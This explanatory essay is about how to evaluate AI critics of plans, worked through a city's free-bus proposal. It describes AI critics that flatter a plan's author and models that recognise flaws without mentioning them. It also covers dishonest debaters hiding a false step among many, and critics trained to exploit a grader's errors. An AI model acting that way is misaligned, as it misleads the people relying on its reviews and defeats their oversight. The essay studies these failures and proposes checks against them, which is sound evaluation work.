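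*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version published in a journal, reports that the adviser had no detectable effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with it than without it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15%. After a correction for testing several effects at once, the gain is less certain (p = 0.09) than the loss (p = 0.02). The difference between the two groups is also unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

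The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar suggestions, but they followed different ones. In the control group, about 41% of the weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business. Among weaker owners with the adviser, the share was about 12 percentage points higher. Lowering prices loses money if it doesn't bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often described changes that fitted their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories at an internet café or finding another source of power for a shop during blackouts. Otis and colleagues looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the results themselves.

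The adviser offered suggestions rather than critiques of plans, but the reader of a long critique must also choose which points to act on. If the free-bus team receives twenty criticisms, a strong team may pick out the one about full buses and hire drivers. A weak team may start with the leaflets because they are easy to reprint. An average over both teams could show no effect even though the critique helped one and wasted the other's time. A study of critiques should therefore measure the planners' skill before the experiment and report the effect on strong and weak planners separately.

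### Helpful, according to the people who received it

Satisfaction surveys cost less than experiments, and their results tend to be more favorable. In the AAAI conference's survey about its AI reviews, respondents generally found the reviews useful. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, they also reported that the reviews were too long, misread some equations and tables, and did not reliably separate significant problems from minor ones. Both opinions can be true, since a long list can still contain several good points. But the experience of the weaker Kenyan owners suggests that a list without priorities may be least useful to the people who need the most help.

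People can also find AI helpful without producing better work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, students who had worked with AI rated it more helpful than they had expected, although it sped up their work less than they had hoped. Human reviewers found no significant advantage in their proposals. Only 19 of the students who answered the questionnaires had worked with AI, so their opinions are weak evidence of what other people would think.

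Low satisfaction can still be a useful warning. If planners find a critic's output so tedious that they stop reading, the critique will have no effect, however good it is. But planners may also dislike a critique because it correctly identifies a problem that is expensive to fix.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

A team can criticise its own plan with a premortem, in which the members imagine that the plan has already failed and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. He wrote that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and credited the finding to 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Consultants and managers have repeated the figure since.

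In the 1989 paper *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain imagined events and compared the explanations. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated the outcome as certain. Whether the event lay in the past or the future made little difference. Since the events were imaginary, nobody could check which reasons were right, so the paper does not support the claim that people identified reasons "correctly". A 30% increase could only describe how many reasons people gave, and a team that lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may have added three bad ones.

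In a later controlled study, published in 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic using either a premortem or another method, such as listing pros and cons, and measured their confidence in the plan. The premortem reduced confidence the most. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but it would be harmful if the plan was sound. Neither this study nor the earlier one shows that teams write better plans after a premortem.

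A premortem can also make failure seem more likely. Fischhoff's students gave an ending a higher probability when they believed that it had happened, and a premortem asks people to believe that the plan has failed. A council could use one to collect possible weaknesses, then ask people who did not take part how likely each one is. The same caution applies to telling an AI model that the free-bus pilot has failed and asking it why, because it will almost certainly give reasons whether or not the plan is any good.

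### When an accurate critic does harm

Even a critic that predicts failure well can make results worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small AI critic to watch other AI models carry out tasks and predict which attempts would fail. Given a step from a failing attempt and a step from a successful one, it would rate the first as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic thought failure likely, the system either undid the model's last action or added a warning.

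On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without the critic and between 35% and 39% with it, depending on the type of intervention. GLM-4.7 answered 70% correctly without the critic and between 67% and 70% with it. The critic rescued some failing attempts but disrupted others that were going well.

Vasudev and colleagues describe the balance with a simple formula. Let p be the share of attempts that would fail without the critic, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of successful attempts that it spoils:

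change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

A critic raises the success rate only if p, the share of attempts that would fail without it, is greater than d ÷ (r + d). Here r is the share of those failing attempts that the critic rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful attempts that it ruins. In a simulation of household chores, a trial run with one model gave r = 12% and d = 56%, so the critic would help only if more than 82% of attempts were failing without it. About 89% were failing, and in the full test the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the best-supported type of intervention.

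Better predictions would not have helped much. On the question-answering test, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a critic that intervened only in attempts that were going to fail would raise the success rate by four to eight percentage points. For one of the models, interrupting at random was about as harmful as interrupting equally often based on the critic's predictions. More detailed warnings made the critic less harmful to one model but reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate further, from 37% to 25%.

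The same formula can describe critiques of plans. Suppose acting on critiques makes 30% of unsound plans sound and 10% of sound plans unsound. If 40% of plans are unsound to begin with, the share of sound plans rises by 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 percentage points. If only 10% are unsound, the share falls by 6 points. A council could make a sound free-bus plan unsound, for example, by cutting the number of drivers from thirty to ten in response to a criticism about cost.

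Planners are probably harder to disrupt than these models were. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first steps of a task, often when the model already had the right answer. A planner can finish a draft, read the whole critique, and then reject parts of it or keep the original plan. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that making two complete attempts and always choosing the better one would add seven to eleven points on the question-answering test, more than perfectly timed interruptions would. A council could similarly have judges choose between the original and revised plans, although they won't always choose the better one.

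### When a good critique has no effect

If the revised plan is no better than the old one, the critique may have been poor, or the planner may have ignored good criticisms or acted on them badly. To find out which, a researcher has to follow each criticism from the critique to the revised plan. Suppose experts grade the criticisms of several free-bus plans, as in the *Nature*-family study, and find ten that are both valid and important. If the planners act on four of them and fix three of the problems, the main obstacle is the six they ignored. A shorter list of criticisms, or a meeting to discuss them, would then help more than a better critic.

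Ignoring a criticism can also be the right decision. A planner who has a signed agreement from the drivers' union should ignore the claim that the union has not agreed. The researcher should ask planners why they rejected each criticism, and have someone check the reasons.

When few planners act on a critique, its effect is also hard to detect. If one planner in five uses it, the average effect on the whole group is a fifth of the effect on those who do. A study then needs about 25 times as many planners as it would if everyone used the critique, because the required sample grows with the square of the reduction in effect. Leaving out the planners who ignored the critique doesn't solve this, because those who used it may be more diligent and might have improved their plans anyway.

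A skilled reviser can also make a weak critic look good. An experienced transport planner who reads a critique about posters may look at the timetable again and notice the missing drivers herself. To separate the critic's effect from the planner's, a researcher can randomly assign both experienced and inexperienced planners to revise with a critique from one of two critics or with no critique. If the experienced planners do equally well in all three groups, the improvement came from their own skill.

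Finally, some revisions change a plan's wording without fixing the problem that was criticized. After reading that the timetable needs thirty drivers, a planner can add the sentence "The city will recruit enough drivers" and leave the budget unchanged. A judge who compares the two texts may count this as an improvement, and it would certainly count as one under a rubric with a point for mentioning recruitment. Judges should check whether the money, staff or dates have also changed.

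## How can a critic score well and still miss what matters?

A critic can score well without helping the planner, just as a planner can please a judge by rewording a plan without fixing it. Each habit below raises a critic's score in this way on at least one method of evaluation. An evaluator can detect most of them by making a small change to the test, such as swapping the plan or hiding its author.

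### Objections that fit any plan

The criticism "the plan should consult more stakeholders" is true of almost any plan, so an expert who grades it for validity will probably accept it. It may also match an item on a list drawn from human reviews, since human reviewers make stock objections too.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared three AI models with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. They used a clustering program to sort the weaknesses the reviews identified into 14 themes. The models complained more often that a paper had compared its method with too few alternatives, while people more often raised the cost of computing. Every experiment leaves out some comparison, so a critic can ask for more without following the paper's argument. A complaint about cost can also be a stock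 objection, and the themes don't show which critics had read closely.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found that 61% of the remedies GPT-5 proposed were new experiments or analyses, compared with 36% for human reviewers. The human reviewers more often asked for a clearer explanation. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that some models routinely object to missing links to code or data, which people mention less often.

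Such objections may still be correct. If most papers lack comparisons, a good critic will say so about most papers. An evaluation should check whether the critic would still object if the comparisons were there.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, tried an early version of this test on GPT-4. They shuffled its feedback so that each paper received comments written about another paper in the same journal and category. The overlap with human reviewers' comments fell from 31% to 0.4% for *Nature* journals, and a similar shuffle for ICLR cut it from 39% to 4%. Most of the matches therefore did not come from generic remarks. But a generic remark can be true of the second paper and still match nothing, because no reviewer of that paper made it. So the shuffle gives little information about the comments that never matched.

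A stricter *swap test* would ask people whether each criticism is true of a different plan:

1. Replace words that give the plan away, so that "bus passengers" becomes "users", but keep the numbers and the reasoning.
2. Show the criticism to raters who have read both plans, without telling them which one it is about.
3. Subtract the share who think it applies to the other plan from the share who think it applies to the right one.

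Suppose 90% of raters agree that the free-bus plan should consult more stakeholders, and 85% say the same of a plan for a new library. The criticism scores 5 points, the difference between the two percentages. "Ten drivers cannot run a timetable that needs thirty" might get 95% agreement for the bus plan and 5% for the library plan, so it would score 90.

Two transport plans may share a real flaw, so a criticism that fits both isn't necessarily generic. One of the comparison plans should therefore be a copy of the original with the flaw fixed. If a criticism of staffing seems just as true of a copy in which the city has hired enough drivers, it didn't depend on the original plan's driver shortage. A criticism that fails this test can still be a useful reminder, but the council could have got it from a checklist.

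Asking a second model is a poor substitute for the swap test because AI reviewers tend to repeat one another. Kim and colleagues found this, and *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) confirms it for reviews that conferences and journals received.

### The right criticism in nineteenth place

The simplest way to raise coverage is to write more. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reviews made a median of 36 points, compared with 11 for human reviews. On ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others.

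To allow for length, the researchers limited each review to the number of weaknesses that a typical human reviewer of that paper listed. They averaged coverage over every possible selection of that size, and GPT-5's lead largely disappeared. Still, some of the extra points were substantive. GPT-5's full reviews covered 46% of the human criticisms classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones.

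Averaging over every selection scores the critic as if it had chosen its points at random. The resulting score cannot show whether GPT-5 put its best criticisms first, which a busy planner needs to know.

Longer lists of criticisms also used to contain more invented problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. Contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, to see whether critiques would mention them. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the planted bug, but also more likely to include imaginary bugs or trivial complaints.

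The researchers could adjust this balance. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. No setting removed the trade-off, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which would be most useful. People working with CriticGPT struck a better balance than the model alone, catching about as many bugs and inventing fewer. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own.

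Invented criticisms seem to be a smaller problem in newer models. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 write more criticisms, its pass rate from a lenient AI grader hardly fell. But someone still has to check every item on a list of 36 criticisms.

A better score counts only the critic's first three criticisms, or however many the planner will really act on. There is a simple baseline for it. If a critic makes *n* criticisms, and the weaknesses they match have a total weight of *W*, three criticisms drawn at random will match an average weight of

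3*W* ÷ *n*

provided that each weakness matches only one criticism. A critic whose own top three do no better than this has found the weaknesses but cannot tell which ones matter.

### Softer criticism for the author

Tests of AI critics usually use documents with no named author, but a planner is likely to write "Here is my plan, what do you think?" Models tend to agree with their users (researchers call this *sycophancy*), so a critic may do well in the test and still be too lenient about the planner's own plan.

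*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that stating an opinion is enough to make a model more likely to agree with it. Claiming to be an expert made almost no further difference. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that models defer more to "I believe" than to the same belief attributed to someone else. If so, "I think the buses have room" would sway a critic more than "the transport department thinks the buses have room". These experiments concern opinions, so they are only indirect evidence of how a critic responds when a planner says she wrote the plan.

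It is also unclear how much flattery harms the work. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised draft emails after getting AI feedback. Those who received objective feedback added more words than those who received mildly flattering feedback, but the final emails did not detectably differ in quality. The researchers had instructed the model to flatter, so the experiment does not show how often models flatter unprompted. It may also understate the harm flattery can do to plans, because flaws in emails are rarely as costly as a flaw in a transit plan that loses a city a year of fares.

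Some researchers measure sycophancy by tone. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), for example, measures how positive a model's feedback is on mathematics, arguments and poems. Tone is a poor guide for plans, because a critique can point out that the drivers are missing, or fail to, whether it is warm or stern.

A council could instead submit the same plan several times with different covering notes. One leaves out the author, one reads "I wrote this and I'm proud of it", and one attributes the plan to a rival department. The council counts how often the most serious criticism appears and how near the top it comes. A critic that finds new faults when the author is a rival is as unreliable as one that leaves out faults when the author is a friend. Until someone has run this check, the planner should present her plan as a stranger's.

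Satisfaction surveys will not show that a critique was too gentle, and such a critique may even score higher on them, because planners may well give gentler critiques better ratings.

### Leniency towards AI-written plans

The style of a plan can also influence the critic. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, had AI reviewers score 100 ICLR papers written by people and 100 papers written by AI from the same keywords. GPT-5.5 gave the AI papers an average of 5.77 out of 10 and the human papers 5.44. Two other models, from Google and DeepSeek, also favoured the AI papers, by smaller margins.

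A model had guessed the results in the AI papers, and nobody had run the experiments. The researchers made sure that the claimed improvements were no larger than those in the matching human papers. The AI reviewers therefore preferred research plans with imaginary results.

Human raters, who did not know who had written the papers, compared the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements (57%) and the AI paper in 10 (33%), with three ties, so the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the most extreme pairs also made some disagreement likely, whatever had caused the gaps.

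Another experiment gives clearer evidence that style affects scores. When an AI rewrote 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. AI-guided revisions also raised scores, but in a sample of 22 revised papers, they addressed only 81 of the 174 complaints that rewriting could have fixed.

A judge model may favor writing that reads like AI output, which can distort tests of whether a critique improves a plan. A planner who revises with AI help will probably produce a plan that reads more like AI writing, so the judge may reward the style. To check for this bias, an evaluator can have a model polish the plan, have a person confirm that every fact, number and date is unchanged, and run the critic on both versions. Any criticism the critic makes of the original but not of the polished version depended on the wording.

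The AI reviewers also favored papers that propose new methods over papers that mainly expose failures or risks. When Li and colleagues matched papers of the two kinds by their scores from human reviewers, the AI reviewers scored the papers on failures or risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. If the same is true of plans, a proposal to audit the bus service could lose to an equally good proposal to expand it.

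### Flaws that a critic recognises but does not mention

A model can sometimes tell that a text is flawed without saying what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found a way to measure the gap. They trained models to summarise passages, to judge whether a summary had a flaw, and to write critiques. They then chose between pairs of summaries in two ways:

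- *By judgement:* they kept the summary that the model considered less likely to be flawed.
- *By critique:* the model criticised both summaries, and they kept the one with the less severe criticism, according to a person who had checked whether the criticisms were valid.

If choosing summaries by a model's judgement gives better summaries than choosing them by its critiques, the judgement contains something that the critiques leave out. This was the case for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, and on summaries the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. For addition and a reading-comprehension test, the critiques worked better than the judgements.

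The gap does not prove that a model has detected a particular flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might instead recognise a writer's style and predict that this writer makes more mistakes. Similarly, a model could give a bus plan a low score for bad formatting without having checked the budget.

The models that rarely mentioned errors in maths problems unless told to check may have had the same gap. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports it for older models on science questions. In *MMPCBench* (2026), newer models that handle both text and images failed to criticise a flawed input in about two thirds of cases. Scores were similar for models of different sizes from the same developer but varied widely between developers, so training may matter more than size.

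One possible explanation is that models detect the problem but give it too little weight to mention it. *DistressBench* (2026) graded AI replies to people in crisis, then had the models judge replies against the criteria their own replies had failed. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify which reply met the criterion but did not rate that reply as better. Only 4% of the lost marks came from criteria the model could not apply. Crisis support differs from bus scheduling, but a critic might likewise detect that ten drivers are too few and dismiss the shortage as an operational detail.

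When the test is to choose the sounder of two plans, a model that recognizes the flaw but never mentions it gets full marks, even though the planner learns nothing about the flaw. A coverage test shows that the model didn't mention the flaw, but not why. To find out why, the council can follow the critique with a direct question, such as "Does the budget pay for enough drivers to run the timetable?", and ask the same question about a repaired plan as a comparison.

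If the critic gives the right answer for both plans, a list of questions to work through may fix the problem. If it can't tell the plans apart, the council needs a different critic.

### Arguments too long to refute

Some critiques persuade because nobody can find the mistake in them. This problem is best known from research on *AI debate*, in which one AI defends a claim, another attacks it and a person judges. The judge should not have to check the whole argument, because the opponent will point to the faulty step.

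*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how a dishonest debater can break a claim into so many difficult parts that the opponent cannot find the false one, even if both debaters know one exists. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has also appeared in experiments.

A critic could do the same to a planner, deliberately or not. Suppose it argues in 40 steps that free buses will increase car trips. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, almost any step a councillor checks will hold up. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. If exactly one step is false, a grader who checks five at random has only a one in eight chance of finding it, and would probably give the critique a high mark.

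Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules for the debate. One debater, the prover, divides the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, only gives each part a probability. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither debater can find a mistake, the estimator wins, so nobody gains by hiding a flaw where it can't be found.

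They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. However, the rules also reject some correct arguments, namely those whose conclusion depends on very small changes in the probabilities of the parts. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error that has since been corrected. The proof concerns idealised debaters and does not show how well language models would follow the rules.

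A planner can apply this idea to the 40-step argument by giving each step a probability of 95%, which implies only a 13% chance that all of them hold. The critic would then have to show which step deserves more confidence. An easier rule is to ask for each criticism in three steps or fewer, with a source for every step. "The timetable needs thirty drivers, and the budget pays for ten" passes easily. Under this rule, the council would miss some criticisms that are intricate but correct.

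### Training a critic to please its grader

Developers can train a critic by rewarding critiques that a grader scores highly. If the grader makes mistakes, the critic can learn to exploit them.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several critiques produces a mild form of this effect. Suppose a grader's score is the critique's true quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 28 critiques will score about 2.8 points above average. Half of that lead, about 1.4 points, will be real quality, and the rest will be error.

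Random grading errors reduce how much a critic improves in training, but consistent errors are more dangerous. If a grader always gives extra marks for technical language, training can keep adding more of it long after the criticisms have stopped getting better. Something similar may have happened to Goel and colleagues' plan-writing model late in its training.

Training can also move a critic along the trade-off between finding problems and inventing them. Before McAleese and colleagues added the search over 28 candidates, training had led CriticGPT to make fewer false claims, but its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT. A council that measured only precision would have missed this loss of coverage.

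Planted flaws make the grader harder to fool. Contractors inserted a bug into most of CriticGPT's training examples, so raters could check whether a critique had found it. Versions trained without these examples did much worse, possibly because raters agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

The developer should also use a second grader, preferably a group of experts, whose scores are never used in training. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the experts' scores stay level, the critic is learning how to score well with that grader without getting better at critiquing plans.

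### A free-bus critique with full marks

Suppose Critic C sends the council 20 criticisms of the original free-bus plan, which includes no money for extra buses or drivers. A judge model accepts 19 of them and finds criticisms that match all six weaknesses on the analysts' list. C's precision is 95%, and its coverage is 100% with or without weights, so it beats Critics A and B on every measure.

The match for the most serious weakness, the full rush-hour buses, is criticism 17: "Peak-time capacity may need further consideration." The council then runs five checks:

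| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Apply criticism 17 to a repaired plan with enough buses and drivers | Raters find it just as true, so it no longer counts. Weighted coverage falls from 100% to 58%. |
| Count only C's first three criticisms | They ask for more consultation, more examples from other cities and a plan for the roadworks. Weighted coverage is 8%, while three picked at random from the judge's matches would average 15%. |
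| Add a note saying that the planner wrote the plan and is proud of it | Criticism 17 is missing from 12 of 20 new critiques. |
| Polish the plan without changing any facts | C makes 13 criticisms instead of 20. |
| Ask whether the rush-hour buses have room for more passengers | C answers no for the original plan and yes for the repaired one. |

The last answer means the council may not need a new critic, because C can recognise the problem when asked about it. The council could ask C for its three most serious criticisms, require a page number or a passenger count for each, and leave the planner's name off the plan.
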